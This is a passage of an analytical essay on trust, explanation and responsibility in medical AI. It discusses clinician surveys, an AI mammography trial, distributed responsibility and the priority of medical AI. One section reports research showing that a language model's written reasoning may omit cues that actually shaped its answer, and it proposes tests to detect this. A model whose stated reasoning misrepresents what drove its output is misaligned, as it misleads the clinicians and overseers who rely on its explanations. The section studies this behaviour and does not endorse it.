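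How much a patient needs to know depends on the decision. The system's error rates may be enough for someone deciding whether to have a second scan, but someone choosing between treatments that affect her life in very different ways has a stronger claim to know why the system recommends one of them.

### What clinicians report about trust

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many professionals want more than evidence of accuracy before they trust a tool. Such evidence should be enough if trust in a tool is only justified reliance.

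Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025. They also used mock alerts in interviews with 11 clinicians. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues take the gap to suggest that trust depends on transparency. The gap doesn't show this, because the two figures come from different questions. A clinician could doubt AI's reliability simply because she has seen it make mistakes.

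Another of their results fits reliabilism fairly well. Three-quarters of the respondents would trust AI advice about a stable patient, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one. The questions did not make the AI more opaque in the second case, so the difference presumably reflects the greater harm a mistake could do. Durán and Jongsma also hold that acting on an output takes more justification when more is at stake.

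Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, collected 287 usable responses in Romania between April 2025 and April 2026. Of the respondents, 87.8% would not trust an AI recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify. Only 52.6% were dental professionals. The others were lawyers, forensic physicians and people such as healthcare administrators and patient representatives. Mihut and colleagues chose these groups deliberately and did not draw a random sample, so the 87.8% figure does not describe Romanian dentists in general.

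The respondents wanted other safeguards just as much, with 91.3% supporting testing on diverse populations and 90.8% supporting legal audits of algorithms. Reliabilists and defenders of institutional explanations could therefore also cite the survey in their favor. Neither survey made people choose between a more accurate system and one that explains itself. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries in which participants did face this choice. They were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

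Surveys also record only stated attitudes. A doctor may say she would never trust an unexplained recommendation and then follow one on a busy night.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

The best evidence for London's side comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI helped radiologists detect cancers and determined whether one or two of them read each mammogram.

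| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates in the last row was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the whole interval is below that limit. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced these cancers.

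The results also suggest that error rates alone can give a patient good reason to go for further tests, whatever the software responded to. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. At a specificity of 98.5%, about 15 women per 1,000 receive a false alarm. A woman recalled after AI-supported screening therefore has roughly a 30% chance of cancer (6.4 / (6.4 + 15)), compared with 25% under the standard procedure.

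But the trial measured cancers, not trust, and radiologists took part in both groups. It also compared AI with no AI, rather than a system that explains itself with one that doesn't, so it cannot show that explanations would have added nothing.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate system may help patients more if doctors make better use of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors are right in 80% of cases on their own. A black box is right in 94%, but they follow it only half the time. An interpretable system is right in 90%, and they follow it nine times out of ten. If doctors follow good and bad advice equally often, the results are:

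- Black box: 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 80% = 87%
- Interpretable system: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%

Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people rejected algorithms that outperformed them, especially if they were experts, had seen the algorithm make a mistake or considered it opaque. London could reply that hospitals should train doctors to follow the better system. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match black boxes, particularly on data with naturally meaningful features, so the choice between accuracy and interpretability may also arise less often than both sides assume.

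Sánchez confirms that doctors do not automatically become more accurate by using an accurate model. In a randomised trial with written cases, doctors who had access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This supports Hatherley and colleagues' point about the gap between accuracy and benefit, but it gives little support to advocates of explanation, because the doctors did not gain from GPT-4's accuracy even though it can give reasons in fluent English on request. The evidence comes from one trial of a model that is now old.

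Doctors do not always make better decisions when they follow AI more often. Sánchez describes studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and in which erroneous advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. An explanation improves decisions if it helps doctors tell good advice from bad, but if it only makes all advice more convincing, doctors will also follow more of the system's errors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. A trial could test this by giving some doctors the outputs alone and others the outputs with explanations, and by including cases in which the AI is wrong.

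### Language models that write out their reasoning

Much of this debate began with image classifiers and risk scores, which produce a label or a number. Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Zohny, in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, argued in April 2025 that this gives doctors something new, which he calls "reasoning transparency". It is the ability to state the steps and considerations behind an output in ordinary language, and it differs from mechanistic transparency, insight into how the system works inside.

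His example is AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations. One part talks to the patient, and another works out what to do next, lists the options it considered and cites clinical guidelines. In a blinded study with simulated patients, AMIE's treatment recommendations agreed with guidelines 89% to 93% of the time over three visits, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care doctors. Reviewers who did not know the source of each plan preferred AMIE's for themselves or their families in 42% of cases and the doctor's in 8%.

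Zohny does not think this removes the black box. He cites research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that a model's answer may depend on cues that its written reasoning never mentions. Writing out the reasoning does seem to improve the answers, since AMIE made things up in 0.7% of cases and versions without this step did so in more than 5%. But a better answer does not prove that the stated reasons led to it. He therefore suggests giving more weight to the citations, which doctors can check.

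Hatherley and colleagues distinguish between explaining why someone reached a judgement and justifying it by showing why it is a good one. If AMIE recommends a drug for a patient and cites a guideline that supports its use in similar patients, the doctor has a justification, however the model arrived at the recommendation. She could use it to answer many of the questions that Mary's doctor could not. But she could not tell from it whether something irrelevant had also influenced the model. Zohny warns that guidelines go out of date and do not cover every unusual patient.

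Researchers can test for hidden influences directly. They could add a misleading remark to a set of patient records, such as a wrong guess by the referring doctor, and count how often the recommendation changes but the written reasons omit the remark. Doctors would then have an error rate for the explanations as well as for the diagnoses.

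## Responsibility for errors and the case for developing medical AI first

Even a well-tested system with published error rates will sometimes harm a patient, and the patient will want to know who is to blame. On a common view that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over their actions and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm and no person seems to meet both conditions.

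Machine learning makes such gaps more likely. In a 2019 book chapter in Portuguese, Gouveia describes the traditional way to build an artificial agent, in which a programmer codes it line by line. The programmer can read and change each rule. Developers don't write a neural network's weights by hand, so they may be unable to predict how the network will treat a particular scan.

In *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues consider it too quick to hold the doctor responsible for errors just because she makes the final diagnosis and the software only advises. The software's opacity makes it harder for her to notice a faulty output, and so harder to meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. She also has no control over the data that went into the software, and she may have relied on the software because a regulator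 recommended it. Two doctors who disagree can exchange arguments, but Ammeling and colleagues doubt that software can take part in such an exchange, even with explainable AI methods.

### Gouveia's principle of distributed responsibility

Gouveia proposes sharing responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm. Ciência Vitae lists his article "A Defense of the Principle of Distributed Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence", published in *Revue Roumaine de Philosophie* in 2019. He summarises a version of the argument in the abstract of a 2025 University of Porto talk, *AI and Responsibility*. Traditional models of responsibility, he argues, require consciousness or intention, which AI systems lack, so no single agent is accountable when AI causes harm. He would therefore base responsibility on causal contribution instead of mental states, which makes everyone whose actions led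 to the outcome responsible, including the artificial agents.

Nobody can blame software because it has no mind, but it doesn't follow that the people around it are blameless. Surgeons are responsible for what they do with a scalpel, which has no mind either. The responsibility gap appears only if the people involved also lacked knowledge or control, conditions that Gouveia's abstract does not mention.

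Hanson defended basing responsibility on causes earlier, in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*. He treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility and assigns it to combinations of people and objects. Giere, in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replies that an object does not become morally responsible just because the outcome could not have happened without it. The reply also works against Gouveia's principle as the abstract states it. The electricity supply and the patient who came for the scan both contribute to an AI diagnosis, but that doesn't make either responsible for an error in it.

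Porter, Ryan and Morgan (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, distinguish causal responsibility from the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Software can be causally responsible for an error. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) also treats moral responsibility as a role within a system of people and machines, which an artificial agent could share. But a hospital can only correct or withdraw faulty software. The software cannot apologise or pay compensation, and it has nothing to lose. If a third of the responsibility for a death belonged to the software, nobody would answer for that third, and the responsibility gap would return. Gouveia's principle is more convincing if it distributes moral responsibility among people only. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification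 of Explainability*, assumes that only people can be responsible and still finds responsibility hard to attribute, because many people and technologies contribute to an outcome at different times.

### A tumour that the software and the radiologist both missed

Gouveia states the principle for AI in general, so applying it to medicine extends his view. Suppose a woman's mammogram shows a small tumour in dense breast tissue. The software gives the image a low risk score. The radiologist sees the score before reading the image and reports the mammogram as normal. A year later the cancer has spread. The details in the table are invented.

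| | What they knew or could have known | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests showed that the software missed more tumours in dense tissue | The training images and the warnings in the manual |
| Regulator | The application gave only average accuracy, but officials could have asked for results by tissue type | Approval and its conditions |
| Hospital | Managers could have compared past scores with later diagnoses, but did not | The choice of software, the time allowed for each image and local checks |
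| Radiologist | She had the image and the score, but no warning about dense tissue | Her own reading and the decision to order another test |

All four contributed causally. If the developer had added more images of dense tissue, the software might have flagged the tumour, and if the radiologist had spotted it, the low score would not have mattered. But causal contribution is a poor guide to blame. Suppose first that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour in a normal reading, and then that no human reader could have seen it. The radiologist does the same thing in both versions, and the same harm follows, but she could deserve blame only in the first. Knowledge and control explain the difference, so Gouveia needs these traditional conditions to decide how much responsibility each person bears.

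The developer is most to blame in this example, because its staff knew about the weakness and could have warned hospitals. The hospital's managers come next, since they could have found the weakness by checking their own records. Because both are at fault, the example leaves no gap in responsibility. If the developer had tested the software properly, the hospital had audited it, and the failure had still surprised everyone, there might be nobody to blame. That may be the correct verdict, as it is when a well-tested drug causes an unforeseeable reaction. The patient could still receive compensation, because legal liability need not depend on fault.

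The radiologist's share of responsibility also depends on how the software affected her reading. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues which found that doctors tend not to question an AI system's output when it matches their own judgment. An estimated 5% to 30% of clinical decisions involved these "false confirmation" errors, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system were. Explanations did not meaningfully reduce the tendency, which weakens the hope that explainable AI will make the doctor a better safeguard. In the missed-tumour case, the radiologist has no reason to ask for an explanation because the software's result matches her reading.

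### Whether responsibility shared by all is borne by none

Critics of shared responsibility fear that each party will blame the others. In *Clinical AI requires living oversight*, Dias Costa, Correia and Nunes (2026) describe how this can happen in hospitals. Doctors blame the algorithm, institutions cite their compliance with standards, and developers blame mistakes by users. Each excuse is partly true, but the patient is left without an answer.

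This is a serious practical problem, but it does not refute the principle. A person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If two lifeguards ignore the same drowning swimmer, neither is only half to blame. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to either the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute that none seems accountable, or the question of whether a group can itself be responsible. If so, large organisations already face the same problem, and familiar remedies may work. The law can let an injured patient claim the full sum from the hospital, which can then recover part of it from the developer. It can also presume that every party is liable unless that party proves it had no relevant duty, though this might discourage companies from developing useful software.

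Without a principle for sharing responsibility, blame may also fall on the wrong person. AIhub describes Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The radiologist is in that position if the hospital gave her thirty seconds for each image and then points out that she signed the report. AIhub adds that people in her position also quietly correct many of the system's errors, and that the system gets the credit for the resulting reliability. Gouveia's principle is most useful here because it directs attention to the people who designed the software and set the working conditions.

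### Human control and continuing oversight

Many recent proposals try to settle responsibilities before anything goes wrong. Several of them use the phrase "meaningful human control", but they locate the control in different places. Santoni de Sio (2021) applies it to the design of the whole system, including the people who work with it, which should match the relevant human reasons and capacities. Omeljančiuk and colleagues concentrate on the clinician. They hold that AI cannot bear moral responsibility, and they propose five requirements:

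- clinical judgement comes first;
- nobody may force automation on clinicians;
- outputs must be traceable and explainable;
- patients must have transparency about the use of AI;
- clinicians must retain their authority.

These rules would help a doctor who disagreed with the software but feared the consequences of overruling it. They would do little about the missed tumour, because the radiologist was already allowed to overrule the low score and saw no reason to. The hospital could do more by having her record her own reading before she sees the score.

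Dias Costa and colleagues put more weight on what happens after a hospital starts using a system. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software, but they argue that certification and documents cannot keep anyone accountable once a system is in use. Their "living oversight" is continuous and makes developers, clinicians, institutions and regulators jointly responsible as stewards. It includes audits after deployment and gives patients consent they can revisit and redress they can enforce.

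An audit that sorted missed cancers by breast density would have a good chance of exposing the software's weakness, though only after that weakness had harmed some women. The parties could not later deny knowing what the audit found, so living oversight fits distributed responsibility better than rules for the clinician alone do. It still needs a named person for each task, since four stewards can neglect an audit as easily as one. Ammeling and colleagues likewise recommend defining each party's duties in advance.

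### The argument of "Putting Health First"

Gouveia is concerned about errors but also believes strongly in the benefits of medical AI. On 15 September 2025 he presented a chapter on the subject, which three critics then discussed with him. According to its abstract, *Putting Health First* argues that society should prioritise developing medical AI over other applications of AI. Gouveia's reason is that medical AI can save lives, reduce suffering and narrow inequalities in healthcare, whereas many other applications serve convenience, consumer preferences or financial efficiency. He considers this priority "morally imperative" in both rich and underserved regions.

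The reasoning comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Gouveia has taken an interest in it for years. His CV lists talks on its ethics in 2021 and 2022, and a public debate about it with the philosopher Peter Singer, one of its best-known defenders. Effective altruists commonly compare problems by scale (how much good solving them would do), tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglect (how few resources they already receive). A standard way to combine these is:

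good per extra euro = (good ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra euro)

The factors on the right stand for scale, tractability and neglect, in that order. The neglect factor is large when a field has little funding, because one more euro then increases that funding by a larger percentage.

Gouveia's abstract appeals to the "global importance" of health and calls the relief of suffering urgent and tractable. It comes closest to addressing neglect when it mentions marginalised and underserved populations, but a population can be neglected even if medical AI is not. *AI for health landscape review to identify promising areas*, published on a forum for effective altruists, lists 258 organisations using AI in health, compiled in about a week. The review divides their work into eight ways of improving health, from diagnostic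 assistance to disease surveillance, and selects six for closer analysis. Its method suggests that "medical AI" is too broad a category to rank as a whole. A tool that reads scans in a clinic without a radiologist may do far more good per euro than one that slightly improves on specialists in a rich city.

### Three objections to the priority of medical AI

The abstract rejects three objections, one of which is that medical AI is hard to put into practice. Topol (2026) expects great benefits from medical AI but also reports substantial obstacles, some of which lie outside the software. In the New York Academy of Sciences' *AI that actually saves lives*, a doctor describes a patient who declined a colonoscopy after a stool test was positive for possible colon cancer. The patient had lost his job and his health insurance. About half of Americans with a positive test do not complete the follow-up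 within six months. If better software found another 100 people who needed a colonoscopy, perhaps 50 would get one within that time.

The difficulty is greatest for Gouveia's claim about inequality. Fondazione Giorgio Cini's *Global Health in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that technology cannot make up for the social and structural inequalities that affect people's health and access to care. A diagnosis helps little if patients cannot afford the treatment. This lowers the estimate of tractability where Gouveia hopes for the largest gains, though it does not defeat the case for medical AI.

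Another objection is that effective altruism is a flawed ethical framework. Critics often say that it favours benefits that are easy to measure and pays too little attention to justice. Gouveia does not need effective altruism to rank medical AI above e-commerce, since almost any moral theory ranks treating cancer above recommending shoes. But to rank medical AI above other life-saving technologies, he has to compare the size of their benefits, which is the kind of calculation the critics distrust.

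The remaining objection concerns the misallocation of resources. Gouveia compares medical AI with other kinds of AI, but a health ministry can also spend its money on nurses, vaccines or clean water. Medical AI could be the best use of AI and still a worse use of public money than these. Resources also can't always move from one kind of AI to another. A retailer that gives up its recommendation software will probably not build a cancer detector instead. Medicine also benefits from general research. Engineers first developed the transformer for machine translation, and Gouveia and Malík now rest their hopes for explanation on it. A strict rule that medical AI must come first might have delayed its development.

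### Driverless cars, finance and a fair comparison

Gouveia writes that autonomous vehicles, financial AI and e-commerce lack the "immediacy and global importance" of healthcare technologies. The claim is plausible for most e-commerce. It is less clear for finance, since software that detects fraud or extends credit to poor households can prevent hardship. Driverless cars are the hardest case for him. The World Health Organization estimated that road crashes killed 1.19 million people in 2021, and they are the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29.

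Disease kills many more. The WHO's cancer agency estimated 9.7 million cancer deaths in 2022, about eight times as many. But neither total shows how many deaths AI could prevent. A fair comparison would multiply the deaths by the share of people the technology reaches and by the reduction in risk for those people. With invented figures for reach and effect, the order can reverse:

- Driverless cars: 1.19 million × 20% reach × 30% reduction = about 71,000 deaths prevented a year
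- AI for cancer: 9.7 million × 50% reach × 1% reduction = about 49,000 deaths prevented a year

If medical AI reduced cancer deaths by 3%, it would come out well ahead of driverless cars. The comparison would also have to include other diseases, non-fatal injuries and the years of life lost, which are greater when the victims are young, and then divide the benefit by the cost of *additional* development. About nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which driverless cars will probably reach late. Medical software that runs on a phone could arrive sooner, which favours Gouveia's position.

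### Whether the priority claim conflicts with the worry about opacity

Gouveia wants more medical AI, though he thinks most of it is opaque and damages trust. These views are compatible. If medical AI is as valuable as he believes, making it easier to understand and trust matters more, because patients who refuse the software and doctors who ignore it lose its benefits. Research on explanation would then be part of the priority he gives to medical AI.

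A harder conflict is over why trust matters. In an effective altruist calculation, it matters mainly because it leads people to accept treatment that helps them. Suppose a black box would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and an explainable system 900, after accounting for people who refuse to use either. The black box is better on this calculation unless explanations have further value that outweighs the other 100 lives. Yet Gouveia also holds that patients must understand the reasoning behind their care, which sounds like a duty doctors have regardless of how many lives are saved. He would have to say how many lives, if any, that understanding is worth.

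The conflict would be sharpest in the underserved regions that he most wants to help. A clinic without a radiologist has the most to gain from software that reads scans, but it also has nobody to question the output or notice a missed tumour. Topol suggests that AI could also improve trust by taking over clerical work and giving doctors more time with patients. That would help where doctors have too much paperwork, but in regions with hardly any doctors, a funder may have to choose between an opaque system now and an explainable one several years later.
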